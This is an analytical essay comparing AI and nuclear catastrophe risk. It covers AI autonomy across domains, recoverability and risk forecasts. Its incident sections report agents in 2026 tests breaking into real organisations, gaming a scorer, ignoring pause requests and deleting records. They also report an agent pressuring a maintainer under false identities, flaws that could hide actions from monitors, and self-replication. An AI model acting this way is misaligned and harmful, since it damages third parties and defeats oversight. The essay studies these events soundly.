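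In OpenAI's count, someone who wants a recipe counts the same as a doctor who asks about a dose, and in both cases a person decides what to do with the answer. The Census figure gives a bakery that uses AI to write adverts the same weight as a power company. McKinsey's figure comes closest to measuring control because it covers agents, which can act, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that drafts letters from one that pays invoices. All three figures could be close to zero for a country even if one firm there let AI run the national grid.

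### Six domains

The table describes common practice, with many exceptions. The last column is a judgment about the harm AI could plausibly cause directly, without nuclear or biological weapons.

| Domain | What AI does | Must a person approve? | Worst plausible direct harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and cloud systems | Writes code, changes settings and user accounts | Often not, for routine changes | Long outages and lost data at many companies, with deaths where hospitals or utilities depend on them |
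| Electricity and industrial plants | Forecasts demand, spots failing equipment | Usually, if safety is at stake | A long blackout or a toxic release that kills thousands |
| Finance | Blocks suspicious payments, trades, scores loans | Often not, for payments and trades | A market crash or days without payments, with few direct deaths |
| Medicine | Reads scans, suggests treatment, adjusts some insulin pumps | Usually, with a growing number of exceptions | One patient at a time, or thousands if many hospitals share a fault |
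| Government services | Sorts applications, flags suspected fraud | It depends on the country and the decision | Hundreds of thousands of people wrongly lose income |
| Military targeting | Finds and ranks targets | Usually, except for some defensive weapons | Hundreds of deaths from one mistaken strike, and more if the mistake recurs |

AI has the most freedom in software. Companies let agents change code, configurations and user accounts, and connect them to email, customer records and finance systems, according to ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*. Security specialists quoted in the article say that firms without good monitoring might not notice an agent doing something it shouldn't, and that an agent may delete data and then report that everything went fine. Some of these specialists sell security services, but companies' own disclosures in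 2026 support their claims.

Checking an agent's work afterwards may also be too slow. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* reports a case, described by Microsoft in November, in which an AI agent went from searching public code to extracting a cloud service's secrets in five minutes. This is only one case, but a security team that answered every alarm within five minutes would have missed it.

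In September, Dario Amodei wrote that in six to twelve months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the whole internet and doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. That would be many times the estimated cost of the CrowdStrike outage, but a dollar figure doesn't imply any particular number of deaths.

Official advice for power stations and factories is much more cautious. In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, such as valves and turbines. The agencies advise operators to keep a person involved in decisions and make sure the plant can fail safely. They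 also say language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions. Because this is guidance and not law, it shows the agencies' concerns more reliably than it shows operators' practices.

A plant's operators could do great harm by ignoring it. In 1984, a gas leak that did not involve AI killed several thousand people at and around a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India.

Nuclear power stations mostly use AI for advice. Diablo Canyon in California uses it to search technical documents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has prepared for AI to do more than advise, and its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023) describes four levels of use, from AI that helps people decide to AI that decides without human intervention. Several companies that design very small reactors want to run them with few or no operators on site, and the commission's staff have been working out how to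 license such plants. These proposals rely largely on conventional automation and on reactors that cool themselves if something fails, so having fewer operators does not necessarily mean using more AI. A very small reactor also contains much less radioactive material than a large one.

In finance, software has acted without human approval for decades, because nobody could check every card payment or trade by hand. In 2012, faulty trading software at the American firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The loss nearly ruined the firm but killed nobody. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks people could easily lose control of AI agents in financial markets. The newspaper also reports that several American banks are restricting what their agents can access.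 In June 2026, the Reserve Bank of India published draft guidance under which banks would classify their models partly by autonomy and would need a way to override or switch off each one.

Doctors still make most decisions in medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by 2025, mostly to help specialists read scans. But some insulin pumps already adjust the dose automatically. In January 2026, Utah began a trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions without a doctor's approval. The trial excludes some riskier medicines, such as opioids, and doctors check only the first few hundred renewals.

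A White House memorandum of April 2025 directs US government agencies to ensure human oversight wherever AI is the main basis for a decision with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the harm automated decisions can do without such oversight. From 2015 to 2019, the government used a simple automated calculation, not AI, to demand repayment of welfare benefits from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. The official inquiry heard evidence about young men who killed themselves after receiving the demands.

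Relative to the possible harm, limits on AI are weakest in military targeting. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every strike. Governments' promises to keep people in charge of nuclear launches don't cover conventional weapons. Some warships have guns that can shoot down missiles by themselves because a person would react too slowly.

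When a person does approve, the check can be brief. In 2003, an American Patriot battery identified a British aircraft as an enemy missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. American forces hit their roughly 10,000 targets in Iran at a rate of over 350 a day. If AI had misidentified 1 percent of them and nobody had noticed, about 100 strikes would have hit the wrong target. A single mistaken strike can kill hundreds of people, as in 1991, when American bombs killed more than 400 civilians in a Baghdad shelter.

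AI therefore acts most freely in software and payments, where a mistake rarely kills anyone, and least freely in plants where a mistake could kill thousands. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that adoption will be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. Military targeting does not fit this pattern well, but they excluded military AI from their argument.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

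These limits describe what people allow AI to do. In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned down. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, they communicated with one another, got online and broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's internal messaging system, and copied some private test data to a public page. By 19 July, they also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the agents did not affect its customers' data or its products.

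METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The most common reason for joining, judging by the agents' written reasoning, was to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer. OpenAI adds that most already had the correct answer and wrongly expected the scorer to reject it, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

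The investigators found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and nothing suggests that they aimed to harm anyone. But 700 agents attacked an unrelated company for the sake of a test score, which suggests that agents can do harm on a large scale without a hostile aim.

The agents also coordinated without anyone telling them to. Some looked for weaknesses while others looked for credentials. At times the rest waited when one asked them to, but some agents ignored requests to pause or got in each other's way. Separate copies of a model can evidently pool their work, so it is riskier to treat them as independent when estimating how many could fail together.

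OpenAI began a full investigation only on 19 July, after an alert and six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. One of its teams had seen some of the unauthorised activity in May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. The independent investigators did not examine how far the break-in went or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so the published account of the damage comes mainly from OpenAI, whose agents caused it. OpenAI had outside security advisers check its findings.

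### Breaches that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had broken into a total of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left them connected.

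In the most serious breach, the model Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached several hundred rows of one organisation's live data. Hindustan Times reports that the model also deleted records. A second model, Mythos 5, published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. A third, an internal research model, got into a company's online application but stopped when it identified the target as real.

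Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' aims. That is fair for a model that had good reason to treat everything as an exercise, and all three models were working only on their assigned tasks. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which eventually described the system as real in its written reasoning in all four of its runs but never stopped for that reason. Anthropic is somewhat reassured that its newest model was the one that stopped, but admits that three incidents are too few to show a trend.

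The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusions, which is a reason to distrust any count based on victims' reports. By September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of another model, Opus 4.6, read a user's personal information on an outside system.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a similar surprise in its own tests. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models and deliberately left internet access on. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its volunteer maintainer, who refused. AISI has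 found no real-world harm as a result.

Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent. Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, whereas Anthropic found breaches in about one in 23,500 of its own runs. The two rates measure different things under different conditions, and neither predicts how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and in some runs it had mistakenly told the agent, in effect, that the task was impossible by permitted means. But some agents misbehaved even with the correct instructions. AISI adds that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

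### Incidents from September to December

In September, news came out that an OpenAI agent had bypassed controls on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It reached non-public files, but nobody has found patient records among them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026). ITPro's description of the target as a "national healthcare database" therefore makes the case sound worse than it was. The same month, OpenAI said its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, according to Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026).

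*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents by mid-October. One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first refused its request. Another found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and made a payment from it. Both agents went ahead even though their written reasoning had raised the question of whether the act was ethical or permitted. Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI learned of or disclosed them only months later.

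OpenAI has since warned more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and is searching about 50 petabytes of data for further cases, according to The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. In October, it still considered the attack on Hugging Face the most severe case it had found. Meta confirmed that one of its models broke into another company's systems during a test and changed something there, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. Meta has not named the company or said what the model changed.

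The incidents continued after companies had promised better controls. On 20 October, about 40 agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for administrators' credentials and confidential test records, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. Trajectory Labs, which ran the agents, had given them an impossible task and told them never to give up. It said they used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI disclosed another incident in November, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an outsider but never ran them.

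In December, the AI company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent that was trying to obtain its cloud credentials, while related attacks obtained such credentials at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). If a person gave the agent that task, the agent did not exceed its authority, and this is a case of misuse.

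None of these accounts mentions a death. The agents reached data, credentials and software, but apparently no system whose failure would injure anyone within minutes. IBTimes UK reports that officials and the companies found ordinary technical faults behind the November failures in email, banking and air travel, although Markwayne Mullin, the US Secretary of Homeland Security, repeated on Fox News a contact's suspicion that superintelligence might be responsible.

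The death toll from these incidents is far below even the lowest nuclear benchmark. Most happened in tests, often with safeguards off, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did. But such agents might be able to do more serious damage, since they stopped at data partly because they were looking for data. Hackers have already cut off electricity in Ukraine, and an agent with enough skill and a reason to look for a power company's controls might do the same, though no incident in 2026 tested this.

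Nobody had installed OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face or given them authority there, so the incidents also weaken the argument that AI is dangerous only where people install it.

### The missing count

It is unclear how often agents exceed their authority. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Many of these came from tests that try to provoke bad behaviour, and most known cases did no real damage, according to *OpenAI и Anthropic расследуют уже десятки тысяч инцидентов с поведением ИИ-моделей* (2026), a Russian summary of her report. Companies run such tests hundreds of thousands of times, so even a low rate produces a large count. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave its test environment or change its settings in 1.5 percent of runs without the usual safeguards, which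 would be 1,500 cases in 100,000 runs. Anthropic rated all the cases it saw as low in severity. California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general calls 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The counts range from 80 to tens of thousands at least partly because people choose to count different things.

Public records of incidents have the same weakness. According to Hindustan Times, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, its highest rate so far. The increase could reflect more incidents or more reporters looking for them after Hugging Face. METR warns in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* that its list relies mostly on public reports and may omit much more severe cases. OpenAI publishes its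 own cases under a voluntary scheme described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor with entries such as *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

All of these record things that went wrong. No public series tracks how many consequential decisions AI makes without approval, including the great majority that go well. Without that number, nobody can tell whether ten failures came from a thousand decisions or a billion, or whether AI's degree of control is rising. A useful series would record, for each domain:

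- how many decisions AI systems made or carried out, and how many of those a person approved first
- how long people took to approve them, and how often they refused
- how many people one decision could harm, and whether anyone could reverse it
- which model and supplier the system depended on
- how often a system acted beyond its permissions, including cases found months later

The time spent on approval matters because "a person approves" can describe very different levels of scrutiny. Suppose two hospitals both report that doctors approve every AI-generated drug order. At one, doctors take 40 seconds on average and reject 5 percent of orders, while at the other they take two seconds and reject none. The second hospital may have better software, or its doctors may not be checking the orders. Its managers could test whether doctors catch errors by adding a few wrong orders to the queue.

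The series would also need a definition of "consequential". If it included every email that a spam filter deletes, those deletions would far outnumber the few decisions that could black out a city. A count of only the decisions that could kill or seriously injure someone would be smaller and more useful.

Such records are possible. California, for example, has required companies that test driverless cars to report how far the cars drove and how often a person or the system itself ended the automated driving. The Reserve Bank of India's draft would make banks list their models by level of autonomy, which would show what each model is allowed to do but not how often it does it. The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log their operation, but companies will not have to publish the logs.

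## Whether the harm could be stopped and repaired

A mistaken decision does less harm if somebody can reverse it in time. Nobody can recall a nuclear missile after launch or undo a detonation, but engineers can switch off most faulty software and reinstall an earlier version. If a software fault cut off the electricity in a city of a million people at noon, the power stations and the engineers would still be there, and the lights might be on again by midnight. A bomb that caused the same blackout would have destroyed the power stations and killed many of the engineers. The software fault could end with a few deaths, and the bomb with hundreds of thousands.

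One of the main disagreements among the three positions is whether the harm could be stopped and repaired. People who think breadth makes AI unlike a nuclear weapon expect engineers to fix failures as they appear, while those who think it makes AI as dangerous fear that repairs will stall because everything the engineers need has failed too. On the third view, AI would kill mainly through other weapons, so whether the harm could be reversed would depend on those weapons.

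### From detection to restoration

Recovery from an infrastructure failure has four stages, and dependence on AI could lengthen each of them.

| Stage | What people have to do | How dependence on AI could lengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Notice the failure and find its cause | The AI system may report that all is well |
| Shutdown | Switch off the faulty system or disconnect it | Other services may stop with it |
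| Manual operation | Run the service by hand or on an older system | Staff may have lost the skill, and the older system may be gone |
| Restoration | Repair the fault and restart everything in the right order | Engineers may need the same AI to find the fault |

People notice a blackout at once, but they may not notice what an AI agent has done. In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office points out that the earliest of the company's 2026 break-ins went unnoticed for about three months. Developers have since tried to shorten the first two stages. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's new monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and automatically pause the model if staff can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a tool that blocks attempts to escape a test before the model can carry them out. These tools monitor the developers' own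 models, so they wouldn't help a power company that hadn't noticed a fault in its control software.

Dependence on AI could matter most during manual operation, which determines how people live until the repair is finished. After the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid, engineers drove to the substations and restored power by hand within hours. Two months later, they were still running parts of the network by hand because the hackers had damaged the remote-control equipment. If nobody had known how to work the switches, the blackout could have lasted much longer.

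There is some evidence that people lose such skills quickly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics who had started using AI to help spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, the doctors found a growth about 28 percent of the time before the clinics introduced it and 22 percent a few months after. The study was small, and other changes at the clinics could explain part of the decline. But the doctors were still doing the procedure themselves, whereas a grid operator whose software acts without approval might get no practice.

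Skill is easier to preserve than equipment. A power company can hold regular drills in which staff run the network by hand, much as airlines have pilots practice in simulators, but it can't fall back on switches it removed to save money.

### How deaths rise with the length of an outage

The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut power to mainland Spain and Portugal for about ten hours. In *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) estimated that Spain had 167 more deaths by the end of the second day after the blackout than it would have had without it, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. Officials had confirmed seven deaths. Women over 84 accounted for most of the estimated increase, perhaps because many of them depended on home nursing or electrical equipment.

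The study found no clear increase in deaths in Portugal, or in Spain over the full week. Some of the victims may have been so frail that they would have died within days anyway. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, which used a different statistical model, found 84 and 83 extra deaths in Spain on the two days after the blackout. Both studies count deaths in the same country on the same days, so their agreement mostly shows that the result doesn't depend on the choice of model.

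Longer outages have killed more people. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, many homes had no electricity for months, and the last got it back almost a year later. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 extra deaths by the end of February 2018, on an island of about 3.3 million people. The hurricane also wrecked houses and roads, so the blackout caused only some of these deaths.

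| Outage | How long it lasted | Increase in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | About 10 hours | 2.4 percent over three days |
| Northeastern United States, 2003 | Up to about two days in most places | 25 percent for non-accidental deaths and 122 percent for accidents |
| Tokyo area, 2019 | Hours to about two weeks | About 11 percent over the first three days |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | Weeks to almost a year | About 22 percent over more than five months |

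The death rate doesn't rise consistently with the length of the outage, partly because the weather differed. Spain's blackout came on a mild spring day, while those in Tokyo and the United States came in hot weather. The Tokyo figure may also be too high, since *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* notes that deaths in the affected districts may already have been rising. Puerto Rico's death toll grew mainly because a moderately higher death rate lasted for months.

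That pattern can help estimate how many people a much larger blackout might kill. Among a billion people, about 22,000 die on a normal day, so a 22 percent increase would add about 4,800 deaths a day. At that rate, the extra deaths would reach 100,000, the benchmark for one destroyed city, in about three weeks. Reaching the 27 million direct deaths in the smallest regional war in the famine study would take 15 years. A long blackout could therefore match a regional war only if it raised the death rate far more than the one in Puerto Rico did.

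Puerto Rico also had help from the mainland, which sent food, fuel and repair crews by ship and aircraft. That would be impossible if the mainland had failed too. The outcome was worse in Iraq in 1991, when bombing destroyed most of the country's power supply. Water pumps and sewage plants stopped, and trade sanctions limited repairs. Ascherio and colleagues (1992) estimated from interviews with families that about 47,000 more young children than expected died in the first eight months of 1991. War and an uprising also contributed, so nobody can say how many died for lack of electricity and clean water.

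### The pauses of 2026

AI developers stopped parts of their work several times in 2026. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training of its most advanced models, including the then-unreleased Astra, for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted a large one on 28 August. On 1 September, it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

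Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. It also stopped training these models on the riskier simulated tasks for several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Most of that training had resumed by the end of August.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted systems. Some agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the internet, and OpenAI repaired the flaws before restarting training.

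Developers can also undo training. In February, Anthropic saw signs that a model called Mythos Preview was learning to fool its training process, for example by writing notes to a reviewer nobody had mentioned. The company discarded three days of training and continued from a copy saved before the behavior appeared.

These cases are good evidence that a company can stop a project on its own computers. They provide little evidence about whether it could withdraw a model that hospitals relied on, because the pauses mostly interrupted research. Fortune reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during OpenAI's August pause.

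The pauses were also voluntary. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but it weakened that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). One company's pause does not bind its competitors. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic was insisting that it did not need to slow down because its safeguards were good enough.

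A company also can only stop harm that it detects. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported finding a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

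### Copies that nobody can recall

A model's weights are a very large set of numbers that store what it has learned. A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers can switch the model off for everyone, but it can't do this after publishing them, because it can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

How much this matters depends on who has the copies. If a downloadable model misreads drug doses, hospitals will want to stop using it, and each can switch off its own copy once it hears about the fault. An attacker who has a model that helps with attacks will keep using it. Withdrawing a dangerous model that was never downloadable might not keep its abilities from attackers for long either. The AI Security Institute found that two recent downloadable models were about as good at hacking as non-downloadable models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to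 ten months for most of 2025.

A model that could copy itself would be even harder to stop, because switching off one computer would leave the other copies running. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of some of the abilities a model would need to copy itself. On 11 such tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The institute still judged the models unlikely to succeed in the real world, because the tests were simplified and a model would have to complete many steps in a row without anyone noticing.

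Newer results are more worrying. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), models broke into vulnerable machines and installed working copies of themselves, which could then do the same elsewhere. Within a year, the success rate rose from 6 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4 to 81 percent for Opus 4.6. But the machines' weaknesses were of known kinds, and the result doesn't show how long the copies would survive if defenders were looking for them.

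In October 2026, Anthropic reported that fairly small models could do many of the separate tasks needed for self-replication but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. It warned that they might manage this by the end of the year if they kept improving at the same rate. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the research, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). He is right that copying a small model across a test network is far from taking over the internet. Still, the abilities have improved quickly enough that the institute's 2025 judgment may be out of date.

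The harm may stop even if copies of an AI system persist. The Conficker worm, a program that began spreading between computers in 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands of machines years later. It did little damage by then because security companies had cut it off from the addresses it took instructions from. A capable AI system might not need outside instructions, so the same defence might fail.

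### Services that cannot stop

People may also have good reasons not to switch off a faulty AI system, even when they can. Suppose a hospital's drug-ordering system has a fault that seriously harms five patients a day. If the hospital has kept enough pharmacists, switching to paper might harm one patient a day through delays, so the managers should switch the system off. If it has dismissed most of them, switching to paper might harm 20 a day. The managers would then do better to leave the system running until someone repairs it, so the same fault would harm more patients.

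The managers' choice would be harder if the systems at thousands of hospitals had the same fault, because the hospitals could not all borrow pharmacists from one another. A supplier could reduce this problem by keeping an earlier version of the system ready, provided that version did not have the fault too.

### Slow loss of control

A blackout or a break-in gives people an obvious reason to act. In the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, each decision to hand more work to AI looks sensible on its own, so no single step gives people an obvious reason to shut the AI down. The people who could order a shutdown may also depend on the system. A finance minister who relies on AI for tax forecasts, payments and legal advice might need its help even to plan how to do without it.

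An early form of this may already be appearing in AI research. Inc. Russia reports that on 30 November 2026, the leaders of the AI Security Institute warned the British prime minister that AI may soon write more code and run more experiments than people can check. Companies would then have to rely on other AI systems to check the work, and any errors those systems missed could affect the next generation of models. At OpenAI, the average researcher already manages nearly six eight-hour days of work by AI agents every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. A researcher who spent eight hours checking that work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it. The institute's leaders acknowledge that their conclusions are partly conjecture and that many of the figures come from the companies.

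Anthropic's experience suggests that people can sometimes notice such a loss and reverse it. By spring 2026, the company was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, and some reviewers were dismissing correct warnings as false alarms. In April, it stopped all changes to these tasks for about a month, found problems in more than 10 percent of them and rebuilt its review process. The company could withstand the delay and had a way to measure the problem. A government that had gradually lost influence over its economy might have neither advantage.

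Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, argues that shutting AI down is harder than it sounds. He thinks developers should probably slow down until they have the security and governance to stop when it matters (Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

### When AI harm would be as irreversible as nuclear harm

| | Speed | Persistence | Reversibility |
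|---|---|---|---|
| All-out nuclear war | Hours or days for the attacks, a year or two for famine | More than ten years of cooling | Nobody can remove the soot |
| Software failure with working backups | Minutes or hours | Hours or days | Nearly complete, apart from any deaths |
| Long failure of power and water | Minutes or hours | Weeks or months | People can repair it, but slowly if equipment is wrecked |
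| AI that spreads its own copies | Perhaps hours or days | Unknown | It depends on whether defenders can remove copies faster than they spread |
| Slow loss of control | Years or decades | Possibly permanent | Easier early on, perhaps impossible later |

Every death is irreversible, so the comparison depends on whether people can prevent further deaths and rebuild. Rebuilding depends on outside help, which Hiroshima had and most places would lack after an all-out nuclear war. An AI failure that left several countries without power for a year might therefore be harder to recover from than a nuclear bomb on one city, even if it destroyed no buildings.

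For AI harm to be as irreversible as that of an all-out nuclear war, at least one of these assumptions would have to be true:

- The failure wrecks equipment that takes years to replace, such as large transformers, in so many countries that none can help the others.
- An AI system keeps copying itself and undoes repairs faster than people can make them.
- People lose so much control over governments and companies that they can no longer decide to take it back.
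- AI helps someone start a nuclear war or release a pathogen that nobody can contain.

No AI incident in 2026 met any of these conditions. The second would require systems more capable than those tested so far, and the third would require people to give up far more control than they have so far. A nuclear war started on false information would require neither, because the missiles are already in place and nobody could recall them after launch, even once the mistake was discovered.

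## How likely each catastrophe is judged to be

Comparing the two dangers also requires probabilities, because a catastrophe that nobody could repair might still be extremely unlikely. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) reports the survey that asked about this most directly. It polled researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field behind today's chatbots, in May and June 2022, about half a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The survey asked whether they agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of the researchers who took a side, 36 percent agreed.

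The results cover only the 327 respondents, out of 480 who completed the survey, who had co-written at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. About 6,300 people met that criterion, so roughly 5 percent of them took part. They weren't a random sample, so the margin of error of five or six percentage points for a random sample of that size doesn't apply. Americans made up 58 percent of the sample, compared with 35 percent of the field's professional association, and more than three quarters of respondents followed the field on Twitter. Women (46 percent) and people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority (53 percent) agreed with the statement more often, so a different mix of respondents could have changed the result.

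### What "plausible" measures

"Plausible" can mean barely possible or fairly likely. If the 36 percent of respondents who agreed all put the probability at 1 percent and everyone else put it at zero, the average estimate would be 0.36 percent. If those who agreed put it at 30 percent instead, the average would be about 11 percent. The 36 percent also includes people who agreed only weakly, and respondents were told to pick a side even if they had only a slight preference.

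In April 2023, Stanford University's AI Index repeated the figure, and news outlets ran headlines saying that a third of researchers feared a nuclear-level catastrophe. Some accounts claimed that they expected one. The survey did not measure what respondents expected, and it covered language researchers, not AI experts in general. Twenty-three percent of respondents both found such a catastrophe plausible and thought their field would do good overall. Michael and colleagues suggest that many of them considered the catastrophe unlikely, or thought the possible benefits outweighed it. The one-third figure may understate concern about lesser disasters, because some respondents said they would have agreed if the benchmark had been less extreme than all-out nuclear war.

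The respondents' comments show that they had different events in mind. Some thought it ridiculous that AI could cause a nuclear war, because nobody would give it the "big red button". Others thought that even an AI system used as a minor indicator could make a disastrous mistake when countries were close to war. The second group was judging whether AI makes nuclear war more likely, so their answers overlap with the risk of nuclear war and don't support the claim that AI's breadth makes it as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

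### Forecasts of both risks

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of various disasters. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-term political and economic questions. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams and could then revise them.

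The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10 percent of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. It defined extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts, in percent. The AI figures come from a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute.

| Event | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
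| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01 | 0.73 | 2.13 |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35 | 5 | 12 |
| Nuclear catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.5 | 1.83 | 4 |
| Nuclear catastrophe | Nuclear experts | 1 | 3.4 | 8 |
| Extinction through AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Extinction through AI | AI experts | 0.02 | 1.1 | 3 |
| Extinction through nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.074 |
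| Extinction through nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.55 |

Only the superforecasters' rows show the same people's estimates of both risks. The 12 percent for AI and the 8 percent for nuclear weapons come from separate groups of experts, each estimating the risk in its own field, and the nuclear group had only 13 people.

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as one caused by AI, but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Dividing the medians suggests that, very roughly, about 18 percent of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about 2 percent of nuclear ones. Hadshar concludes that superforecasters consider AI half as dangerous as nuclear weapons, but this is true only for disasters that kill a tenth of humanity, not for extinction.

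The threshold of 800 million deaths also excludes much of what people fear from nuclear weapons. Even the all-out war in the famine study directly kills 360 million people, so it would count as a catastrophe only if several hundred million more starved. A forecaster who expected a nuclear war but doubted nuclear winter could therefore give a low probability of a nuclear catastrophe. The median superforecaster gave a 4 percent chance that a single nuclear attack would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030, eight times the estimate for a nuclear catastrophe by the same date.

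Few people changed their minds over four months of discussion, although the organisers paid for persuasive arguments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and disease. Some of the disagreement may reflect how dangerous people think the world is in general.

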